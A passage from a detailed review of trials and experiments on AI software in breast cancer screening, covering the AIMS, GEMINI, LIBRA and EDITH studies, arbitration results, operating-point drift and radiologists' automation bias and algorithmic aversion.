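During the consultation, Hologic, which makes mammography machines, urged the committee to introduce AI gradually, starting with triage. The committee replied that this was unlikely to be feasible, because each use of AI raises different problems that need their own studies. This standard is demanding but reasonable, since a trial of triage cannot show how an arbitration panel will treat flags from software that has replaced a reader.

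The committee also pointed out a limit of research on old mammograms. If software flags a woman whom both readers cleared years ago, researchers cannot go back and give her a biopsy. They can only check whether doctors later diagnosed cancer, whereas researchers running a prospective study can recall her at once.

In May 2023 the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study. Its advice remained the same in 2026, according to Clarisse de Vries of the University of Glasgow, who led one of that year's studies (Times Higher Education, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, 2026).

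### Replacing the second reader on old mammograms

The AIMS study (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) evaluated Google's mammography software in two papers. The NIHR funded the study, and Google supplied the software and employed many of the researchers. The first paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, covers 115,973 women from five English screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016.

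The researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. They counted 2,001 cancers, with 876 found at the original screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next round. The software flagged 54.1% of these women and the first reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures look low because many of the cancers were invisible or barely visible at the original screen. The software's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2% for the first reader.

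The software flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers. Where the researchers could check the location, it had marked the right spot in 58% of these flagged cases, so it correctly located about one in seven of the interval cancers. In most of the other flagged cases it had marked the correct breast, which could still have led to a diagnosis if doctors had examined the whole breast.

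The researchers simulated replacement by substituting the software's result for one of the two recorded human readings. They counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings and kept two human readers for women whose images the software could not process.

| Simulated result | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human screen readings | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
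| Total work, in equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000, where all recalls go to arbitration | 8.7 | 10.2 |

Total reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers flagged rose by 17.7%. One reader plus the software flagged 231 cancers that two readers had missed, and missed 40 that two readers had flagged. Of these, 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40 were invasive or high-grade in situ.

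That is almost six cancers gained for each one lost, but the simulation did not include arbitration. It counted a cancer as detected if either the reader or the software had flagged the woman, whether or not a panel would have recalled her. The 231 cancers came to light only later, so panels would have been looking at images that two experienced readers had passed as normal.

### What remained after arbitration

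In the second paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), people carried out the arbitration. The study used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The 22 NHS readers recruited for the study worked in pairs to settle 8,732 cases, of which 3,449 came from double reading by two people and 5,283 from reading by one person and the software.

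The pairs saw each woman's mammograms, any images from her previous screen and the human readers' opinions. In the AI cases, they also saw the areas the software had marked, but not its score. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care.

The table gives the number of cancers flagged before arbitration and the number still marked for recall afterwards, both calculated from the published percentages.

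| When doctors found the cancer | Two readers: before | Two readers: after | Reader plus AI: before | Reader plus AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, one reader plus the software flagged 70 more cancers than two readers did, or 17% more, which closely matches the larger simulation. After arbitration, the difference was 9 cancers. The detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

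The result still supports replacement as a way to save work. Warren and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. At the lower limit, reading with AI would detect about 5 fewer of the 723 cancers. The recall rate was 3.9% with AI and 4.2% without.

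The comparison gives the human readers an advantage, because the original process had already caught the cancers found at the original screen. Even so, the study's own panels dismissed 26 of these 352 cancers when both readers were human. Arbitration therefore varies with the people who do it and their working conditions, even without AI.

Replacement increased the number of arbitrations by 53%, but the effect differed greatly between the two centres. At the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration, the number rose from 891 to 2,158. The other centre sent every woman flagged by either reader, so it already had far more arbitrations, and the number rose from 2,558 to 3,125. To estimate its own saving, a programme needs to know which rule each centre follows.

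Warren and colleagues report a 40% fall in reading time, again counting each arbitration as five readings. Their counts give this figure only if the total for double reading leaves out its own arbitrations. Including them reduces the saving to 34%. Adding the 4,354 women whose images the software could not process, and who would still need two readers, reduces it to about 31%, close to the 32% in the first paper.

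### Why panels overruled correct flags

The panels overruled the software in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screen, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next round. The panels also overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. Without the panels, far more healthy women would have been recalled.

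Arbitration worked well for cancers that the original readers had found, but not for those diagnosed later. By itself, the software flagged about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers. The panels dismissed 80 of them, or about 76%, and dismissed 74% of the false alarms. On this rough calculation, the panels were no better than chance at telling which of the software's less obvious flags were right.

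Some of the dismissals were reasonable given what the panels could see. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. Of these, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, only the cancer in 24, the cancer along with other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in 4. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer in general. The extra marks may have distracted the panels or made the correct mark less believable.

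Earlier mammograms also played a part. They were available for 75% of the overruled cases but only 51% of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. The software did not use them, but the panels could use them to check whether a suspicious area had changed since the last screen. An unchanged area is often harmless, so this comparison helps remove false alarms. It can also lead readers to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

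The readers had limited trust in the software. Of the 21 who completed the final survey, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it unreliable for women with earlier images. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, and they trained mainly with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. They saw no scores, so they could not tell whether a flag was just above the operating point or far above it.

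Warren and colleagues suggest showing the software's confidence, training it to use earlier images, reducing false marks and giving readers feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. They also mention sending women with very high scores straight to recall, without arbitration. Readers need information that helps them tell cancers from false alarms, because if they simply trusted the software more, they would accept more of both.

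Not all 93 dismissals were missed opportunities, either. If doctors had recalled these women, they might have found nothing in some of them, especially those diagnosed three years later. The study could not test this because it could not recall anyone.

Two Google employees, Xi and Golden, report the 93 overruled cases in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026) but still conclude that AI-enabled screening could increase detection. That conclusion is based on the software's own readings, and the study found no significant increase after people had arbitrated.

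### The live test and the new operating point

The AIMS researchers had adjusted the software's operating point for each service using old mammograms. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they tested those settings on new mammograms from 9,266 women at two London services with 12 screening sites. The readers never saw the software's results. The software flagged far more women than the researchers had intended.

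| Share of women flagged | First human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original operating point | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, original operating point | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the software's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, they raised the operating point. Service 1 then just met the target, but service 2 was still well above it. If the software had been replacing a reader, the original settings would have overwhelmed the arbitration panels.

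The original settings came from mammograms taken around 2016, and the services had since changed some of their machines. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective, particularly at service 2.

The software still separated cancers from normal images about as well as before, scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98% of the time in both the old and the new data. But the scores had shifted upwards, so a threshold that once flagged a suitable number of women now flagged too many.

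The researchers relied on recall rates because these are available within days. But a suitable recall rate does not prove that the software is finding enough cancers. Raising the operating point can only reduce the number of cancers it flags, and the 73 cancers in the whole test were too few to measure the loss precisely. A shift in the opposite direction would be more dangerous, because the software would flag fewer women and the lighter workload might look like an improvement.

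Other makes of machine could cause problems too. In the arbitration study, sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers, but Siemens images made up 0.9% of the software's training data. Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the British programme.

The test also exposed practical obstacles. The national computer system could not automatically record the software's results, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to organise their reading.

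### GEMINI: an extra reader in Aberdeen

GEMINI did recall women because of the software's findings. The study, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 10,889 women screened by NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland between February and October 2023. It used Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, which is now part of DeepHealth. The NHS AI in Health and Care Award funded the study in partnership with the NIHR. Some authors worked for the supplier, but the company could not access the workspace where the university and NHS team analysed the results.

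Two people read every mammogram, with arbitration if they disagreed, and none of them saw the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the software's marks. They were instructed to recall women with visible suspicious findings or subtle changes that might be cancer.

The software sent 1,345 women (12.4%) to this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Ordinary double reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%, or 1 per 1,000 women. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. An ordinary arbitration panel had already considered and dismissed four of the 11, so extra review prompted by software can sometimes find cancers that arbitration has missed.

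The senior readers dismissed 96% of the flags, most of them within 30 seconds. In just over half of the dismissals, they saw no notable change from the previous mammogram. About 20% of the women they recalled had cancer, close to the 22% in the centre's routine screening. The readers found some cancers among many false alarms, but it took about 122 reviews to find each one.

GEMINI's gain of 1 per 1,000 is much larger than the 0.2 per 1,000 that remained after arbitration in AIMS, but the two figures measure different things. GEMINI added the software to two human readers, and its senior readers had instructions to act on subtle signs. It could also diagnose cancers immediately, whereas AIMS could count a cancer only if doctors had diagnosed it within 39 months. AIMS therefore left out slower-growing cancers, including any that would never have caused harm.

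de Vries and colleagues only simulated the use of AI as a second reader. In their main design, the software replaces the second human reader if it and the first reader both clear the woman. If either flags her, the second person still reads the mammogram. The researchers combined this with the live extra review and estimated that the whole arrangement would raise detection by 10.4% with almost no change in recalls. The simulated replacement avoided about as many recalls as the extra review had added.

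The widely quoted workload saving of "up to 31%" is based on one person doing each extra review. GEMINI used two or three reviewers. The saving would be 25% with two and 19% with three.

The simulated replacement missed none of the 106 cancers found by double reading. With so few cancers, the true loss could still be nearly 3%. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would have made the same decisions without a human second reader. GEMINI did not yet have three years of follow-up for interval cancers, so it could not measure how many cancers the readers and the software had both missed.

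As in London, the operating point was a weakness. Kheiron recommended adjusting it before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals. At the setting used for the live review, the software flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre. The centre also postponed changes to its mammography machines during the study to keep the scores stable, which a screening service could not do indefinitely.

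### LIBRA: showing the software's opinion to half the panels

LIBRA, a study in Leeds, used random assignment to examine how the same software affects arbitration. *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), its entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, describes the design. Kheiron sponsored the study, and funding came from the same NHS and NIHR award scheme that supported GEMINI.

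The plan was to include about 6,900 women, enough to produce 1,320 arbitrations. Two people would read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. For a random half of the women, the arbitration panel would also see that result, and a flag from the software alone would trigger arbitration. For the other half, the software would analyse the mammograms only afterwards.

The main outcome is how often the panels agree with the software in each half. If panels that see its output agree with it more often, the software has probably influenced them. AIMS could not isolate this effect because readers always saw the marks in the AI cases. But LIBRA keeps both human readers, and panels may treat a flag from the software differently when two colleagues have cleared the woman than when only one has.

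### How EDITH assigns women and readers

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) tests replacement and triage in the same trial. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and Fiona Gilbert of the University of Cambridge lead it. Taylor-Phillips worked on the review for the National Screening Committee, and Gilbert led the CADET II trial of older software. The NIHR has provided £10 million for EDITH, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

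About 30 screening centres will take part. Each will use one AI product, chosen at random, and run all three arms of the trial. The researchers plan to use four products that they have tested for accuracy, but the announcement does not name them. The trial randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a clinic on a given day has the same kind of reading. This suits British readers, who read mammograms in batches. The arms are equal in size, with about 220,000 women in each.

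| Arm | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two people | Disagreements, under the centre's usual rules |
| Replacement | One person, then the software | Disagreements between the person and the software |
| Triage | The software, then one person if the likelihood of cancer is low or two if it is high | Disagreements, and every case with a very high score |

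The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes the design. In the replacement arm, the person reads each case before the software does, so the software's result cannot influence the first reading. In the triage arm, readers know the software's score before they begin, as readers did in MASAI. However, a lone reader cannot dismiss the cases with the highest scores, because these always go to arbitration.

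Women are included unless they opt out, and they do not learn which arm they are in. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that a person will look at every image and that at least two people will make the "final decisions about cancer detection". The second assurance can apply only to some women, because in the replacement arm nobody else looks at a mammogram that one reader and the software have both cleared.

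Each centre begins with a short set-up phase in which two people read every mammogram and may also consider the software's result. This lets staff get used to the software and check that it works as expected. In light of the London test, it is also an obvious time to check whether the operating point suits the centre's machines.

Some women have breast implants or non-standard images that the software cannot read. Two human readers will read their images, but the women will still count towards the arm to which the trial assigned them. This makes the result realistic, since a national service would also have to use two human readers for these women, but it dilutes any benefit. If the software cannot read the images of 10% of women, it has to find 1.1 extra cancers per 1,000 among the rest to raise the overall rate by 1 per 1,000.

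### What would count as success

EDITH has two main outcomes, cancer detection and recall. Based on MASAI's result, its researchers consider detecting 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful improvement. They will accept at most 2 extra recalls per 1,000. Women are recalled before cancer is diagnosed, so an arm that meets the detection target can add only about 1 false alarm per 1,000.

EDITH's combined requirements for cancer detection and recall are strict. GEMINI's extra review found 1 more cancer per 1,000 women but led to 5 more recalls per 1,000. It would fail EDITH's recall test unless replacing the second reader prevented as many recalls as the Scottish simulation predicted. Recalls did not rise in AIMS, but if arbitrators in EDITH behave as they did in AIMS, the replacement arm may find only a fraction of the extra cancers the trial is meant to find.

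The trial is large enough to detect 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women. English screening finds about 8.4 cancers per 1,000 women, so the estimated difference between two arms should be accurate to within about 0.6 per 1,000, ignoring any similarity between women screened on the same day. An observed gain of 0.6 per 1,000 would then be enough to rule out a difference of zero. However, the registration describes the test as ruling out differences smaller than 1 per 1,000, which, taken literally, would require an observed gain of about 1.6.

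An arm that does not improve detection could still be useful, because a service short of readers might be satisfied with finding the same number of cancers with far fewer readings. The ISRCTN entry lists workload, arbitration rates and costs as secondary outcomes, and with this many women the trial should rule out all but a small loss in detection.

EDITH's results for individual products will be much less precise. If the centres are divided evenly among four products, each will have about 55,000 women per arm, and the margin of error will double to about 1.1 per 1,000. The researchers therefore plan to run all the products on stored mammograms from the trial to find which works best with each make of machine. This will compare the products' accuracy, but not how arbitrators respond to each product's marks.

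NHS England says that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, which probably means part of each person's time. Scaled up to Britain's 2.1 million screenings a year, the Norwegian estimate by Hovda and colleagues implies that replacing one reader would save the equivalent of about 28 full-time posts, before accounting for any extra arbitration. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the trial but told LBC that it would not be a quick fix (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). More than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

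### Waiting for the interval cancers

The main analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, before the interval cancers are known. The researchers will do the final analysis only when everyone has had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. They registered a plan to recruit from May 2026 to November 2028, but recruitment began about six months late. If it takes three years, as NHS England expects, the last women will not complete their follow-up until late 2032.

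Ministers may therefore have to decide whether to adopt AI on the basis of detection and recall alone, or wait about three more years for data on interval cancers. If they adopt it before then, they will not know how much of any gain in detection is overdiagnosis.

EDITH should provide much better evidence than MASAI could. At about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each arm will have around 660 interval cancers, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI. If replacement makes no difference, the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates should run from roughly 0.9 to 1.1, which is narrow enough to rule out the 15% increase that MASAI could not exclude.

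Rare mistakes will be harder to study. At the rate in the CO-OPS records, the replacement arm will include about 170 cancers that only a second human reader would have flagged. The software will flag others that the second reader would have missed. Any of the 170 that the software misses will appear later among hundreds of other interval and next-round cancers. To identify them, researchers will have to go back to the original mammograms and compare the visible signs with the software's scores.

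By 2032 the suppliers will probably have replaced the versions that the trial tested. The researchers also plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national launch. The programme would need this method to tell whether EDITH's results still apply to newer software and machines.

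## Experiments on how readers respond when the AI is wrong

In MASAI and the Danish programme, one person still reads every mammogram that the software rates as low risk. That reader can correct the software's mistakes only by judging the image independently. Screening trials show little about whether readers do so, because nobody knows at the time which of the software's results are wrong. Researchers can test this in an experiment by showing readers wrong software results for images whose diagnosis is already known, and recording how the readers respond.

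### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had made these suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

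| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience reduced the effect of wrong AI suggestions but did not remove it. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in screening would mean unnecessary recalls.

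These falls probably exaggerate the effect a wrong result would have in a clinic. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, and right advice may have raised the figures in the middle column. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the exact category, even when a neighbouring category would have led to the same decision about the woman. The figure for very experienced readers comes from only 60 ratings, and no patient's care depended on them.

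Some of the radiologists might have made the same mistakes without the AI. Other experiments have the same problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, whether or not the suggestion caused the error.

A small experiment with brain scans avoids this difficulty, because nine readers assessed the same 20 cases with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience may therefore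 protect readers better than the mammography figures suggest, at least against false alarms.

Wrong advice was also far more common in the mammography experiment than it is in screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software cleared 23 women whose cancer a radiologist had flagged, or about one in every 2,400 women screened. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about two such cases. It is hard to tell how this difference affects the result, because frequent mistakes give readers more chances to become suspicious of the software, but readers may also take an experiment less seriously than their work.

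### Explanations and warnings

Some of the same researchers tested whether readers resist wrong advice better when they can see the reasons for it. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms, with a simulated AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists rated 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

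The radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and did so in 84% of cases. When they didn't, 61% of their ratings were correct. If that is roughly how accurate they would have been without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points and incorrect ones lowered it by 33. These estimates are rough because the radiologists chose when to look and may have skipped the suggestions in easier cases.

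Some of the radiologists could also see a heatmap of the suspicious areas, or a chart of the features behind the AI's suggestion. Others first watched a video that praised medical AI, criticised it or did both. None of this made a significant difference to their errors. With 92 people in seven groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. More than half of the radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, compared with about a hundred for an English screening reader, so they may have relied on the suggestions more than a screening reader would.

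Still, the result is discouraging for two popular safeguards. Dratsch told RSNA that it might help to show readers how confident the system is, teach them how it reaches its results and make them feel accountable for their decisions. The heatmaps, charts and videos were close to the second suggestion, but the experiment did not test the other two.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a better result for retinal screening. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs without AI, with the AI's grade and confidence, and with boxes around the areas that most influenced that grade. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. However, readers can become faster and more accurate on average while doing worse on the images that the AI gets wrong.

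### How real software shifts a reader's threshold

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used real software, the same product as in ScreenTrustCAD, and reproduced the full Swedish double-reading process. Three radiologists shared the readings and consensus discussions for 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with the software's scores and marks displayed.

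| | Original screening | Experiment without AI | Experiment with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms. Without AI, they had flagged many more women than radiologists do in ordinary practice, probably because they noticed how common cancer was in the set. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its results moved their judgements back towards it.

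Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, a reader's threshold moves towards the software's, so the reader can miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, or the reverse. In the second, the reader repeats the software's mistakes, which makes both kinds of error more common. A shift in threshold might be welcome in a screening programme if it made radiologists more consistent, but repeating the software's mistakes has no benefit.

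After seeing the AI's result, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative, and 57 of those were of women with cancer. Most of these changes involved findings they had rated only mildly suspicious, and they changed their readings less often when they had seen several signs of cancer. This suggests that a reader who notices an obvious cancer will probably not dismiss it because the AI wrongly gives it a low score, but a low score could still lead the reader to look less carefully and not notice the cancer. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, though this may be partly because the radiologists were reading the images for the second time.

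The fixed order weakens the comparison because some of the changes could have come from practice. Two of the three radiologists were also authors of the paper.

### AI or a colleague as first reader

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists in France respond to a first reading by AI. Four radiologists were the second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For a random half of each radiologist's cases, the marks on the images came from Breast-SlimView, software made by the French company Hera-MI, where one of the authors works. For the other half, the marks came from one of five radiologists.

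The boxes looked the same in both halves. For a random half of the cases, chosen separately, the researchers told the second readers who had made the marks, and for the rest they concealed it. The second reader could accept, remove or add marks and made the final decision, with no arbitration. The results count each breast separately.

| Result | Radiologist read first | AI read first |
|---|---|---|
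| Readings in which the two readers agreed | 92.8% | 80.3% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |

Readers disagreed nearly three times as often when AI had read first, and the final decisions were less accurate. Much of the lost accuracy came from the AI's false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which gave it a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Second readers removed many of the extra false alarms, but not all.

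Second readers were more critical of first readings by AI than of those by their colleagues. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI had made the first reading. Second readers also corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source of the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. These percentages combine AI and human first readings, so they support telling second readers the source but don't isolate the effect of knowing that it was AI.

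This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but it also led second readers to remove 13 correct marks. All 13 were the software's, and second readers never removed a correct mark by a colleague. Part of what Sossavi and colleagues describe as greater scrutiny may therefore be a general readiness to overrule software, which helped here because so many of the software's marks were wrong.

The scrutiny also applied mostly to false alarms. Human and AI first readers together missed cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of those. These cancers may have been hard for anyone to see, or the absence of a mark may have influenced the second reader. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every second reader saw the first reader's marks.

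False alarms were also harder to correct when they looked more like cancer. Second readers rejected 63% of the software's marks on large harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

These percentages would not apply in a screening service. At a normal cancer rate, the second readers would have recalled 17% of women after a human first reading and 21% after an AI first reading, several times the rate in European programmes. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they worked with only one AI product, set at a threshold that produced many false alarms.

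Prior experience of the software may help explain why the French radiologists were sceptical and those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were not. The French radiologists had read a summary of the software's accuracy and common failures, and then repeatedly saw it raise false alarms. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Critical videos made no difference to the 92 radiologists, so seeing the software fail may affect readers more than being told that it can.

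### Rejecting correct findings

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. The London arbitration panels that overruled 93 correct AI flags may have shown some of this aversion. Stronger evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, where panels' decisions affected real patients.

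| Who flagged the woman | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, but not the software | 57.2% (360 of 629) | 2.5% (9) |
| The software and one radiologist | 38.6% (244 of 632) | 25.0% (61) |

By these counts from Dembrower and colleagues, doctors confirmed cancer in 9.7% of the women flagged by the software and one radiologist, but in only 1.4% of those flagged by two radiologists but not the software. Yet the panels were more likely to recall a woman when two radiologists had flagged her. They may have had good reasons in individual cases, but on average they gave too little weight to the software.

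Nearly all of the software's negative results are right, and agreeing with one takes no effort. A positive result creates work and is usually a false alarm. Over time, the same reader could easily learn both to accept the negative results and to dismiss the positive ones, and either habit would lead to missed cancers.

### Showing the result before or after the decision

A programme can hide the software's result until the reader has decided. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 people who had no training in reading mammograms. They searched a set of images, 10% of which contained a cancer. The computer's marks were either visible from the start or shown only after people had given an answer, which they could then change. People missed 29% of cancers when the marks came first and 21% when they came afterwards, with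 no significant difference in false alarms.

The improvement from showing the marks afterwards came from images in which the computer had marked the wrong place. When it had marked the cancer correctly, people missed slightly more cancers if the marks came afterwards. When it had marked nothing, the order made no significant difference. This last result matters for screening because when software misses a cancer, it gives the image a low score and no marks.

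One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they know a computer will check their work. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image when they expected marks to appear afterwards. Hiding the computer's result stops readers from following it, but they still know it exists.

Letting readers choose whether to see the marks may not work either. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could call up the marks after a first look but did so in only 34% of cases. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always visible, though they raised fewer false alarms.

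The wording and frequency of messages also matter. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments with 152 participants, again not medical readers, in which a text message replaced the marks. In two, a message appeared only when the computer suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Absent" when the computer found nothing.

People missed more cancers when every image had a message, mainly because they missed more of the cancers that the computer had failed to flag. They missed the fewest when only suspicious images had a message and it was a definite "Cancer Present". If radiologists behave the same way, alerts like those of the German safety net are safer than a "normal" label. The evidence is indirect, because different people took part in each experiment and 10% of the images contained cancer.

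### Whether rare mistakes are harder to catch

Researchers need enough mistakes to measure, so their experiments contain many more than a screening programme would.

| Experiment | Readers | AI results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 radiologists | 18% |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 radiologists as second readers | 26% |
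| Kunar | 20 untrained people in each experiment | 27% |
| Patterson and Kunar | 152 untrained people | 33% |

Cancers that the software missed but a radiologist could see were rare in ScreenTrustCAD. At the same rate, an experiment would need about 120,000 readings to include 50 of them, far more than any of these experiments had.

Research suggests that readers would do worse when targets are rare. Kunar describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People facing a long run of empty images stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. She also cites work in which a computer's wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

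Trained readers also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to routine clinical reading, so that cancer appeared in about 1% of cases. Readers missed cancers there that they found in an experiment where half of the cases contained one. The readers also knew that the second setting was an experiment, while the first was part of their everyday work, but the researchers would have expected them to be more careful with what seemed to be real patients.

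When AI triages mammograms, cancer is even rarer among those with low scores. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists who know they are reading low-risk images to flag fewer of them. That would reduce false alarms but also make radiologists less likely to notice a cancer that the software had scored too low.

### Which mistakes each workflow invites

Suppose again that 80 women have cancer, and that the software and the reader each miss 20 of them, including 11 that both miss. Each then finds nine cancers that the other misses.

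If the reader does not see the software's result, as in Stockholm and in EDITH's replacement arm, that result cannot cause the reader to dismiss any of those nine cancers. All 18 cancers go to arbitration, where the main danger is that a panel dismisses the nine that only the software flagged.

If the reader sees the score first, as in MASAI and EDITH's triage arm, the software's marks may help the reader find the nine cancers that only the software would otherwise catch, but a low score could lead the reader to dismiss the nine that only the reader would otherwise catch. The "normal" label in PRAIM carries the same risk. When the reader defers to the software, the records show only two negative results, so nobody knows they disagreed.

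An alert shown only after the reader has judged the images, like PRAIM's, avoids that risk. It can still fail if the reader dismisses it or searched less carefully because they expected one.

In retinal screening where graders read only the images the software flags, hiding its result from them does not affect the patients it clears, because no grader sees their images. Among flagged patients, a grader may dismiss real disease by trusting the software too little or refer healthy patients by trusting it too much.

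A breast screening programme that shows its readers low AI scores could use the method of Evans and her colleagues to measure how those scores affect them. It would add old mammograms with visible cancers and wrongly low scores to the routine list, hide the scores from half of the readers, and compare how many cancers each half found.

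## Cancers that AI scored as low risk

Lowering the operating point catches cancers that score just below it, but does little to catch those with scores so low that the software's output gives no reason to suspect an error. Researchers have studied missed cancers in several collections of old mammograms to find out how often such errors happen and whether a person would have seen the cancer.

### Seven cancers in Malmö

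*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* gives the most detailed account. The researchers ran Transpara 1.4.0, an early version of the software used in MASAI, on 9,581 mammograms from Malmö, Sweden. Radiologists had found 68 cancers in them, and the software gave seven of these (10%) a score of 5 or less out of 10. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

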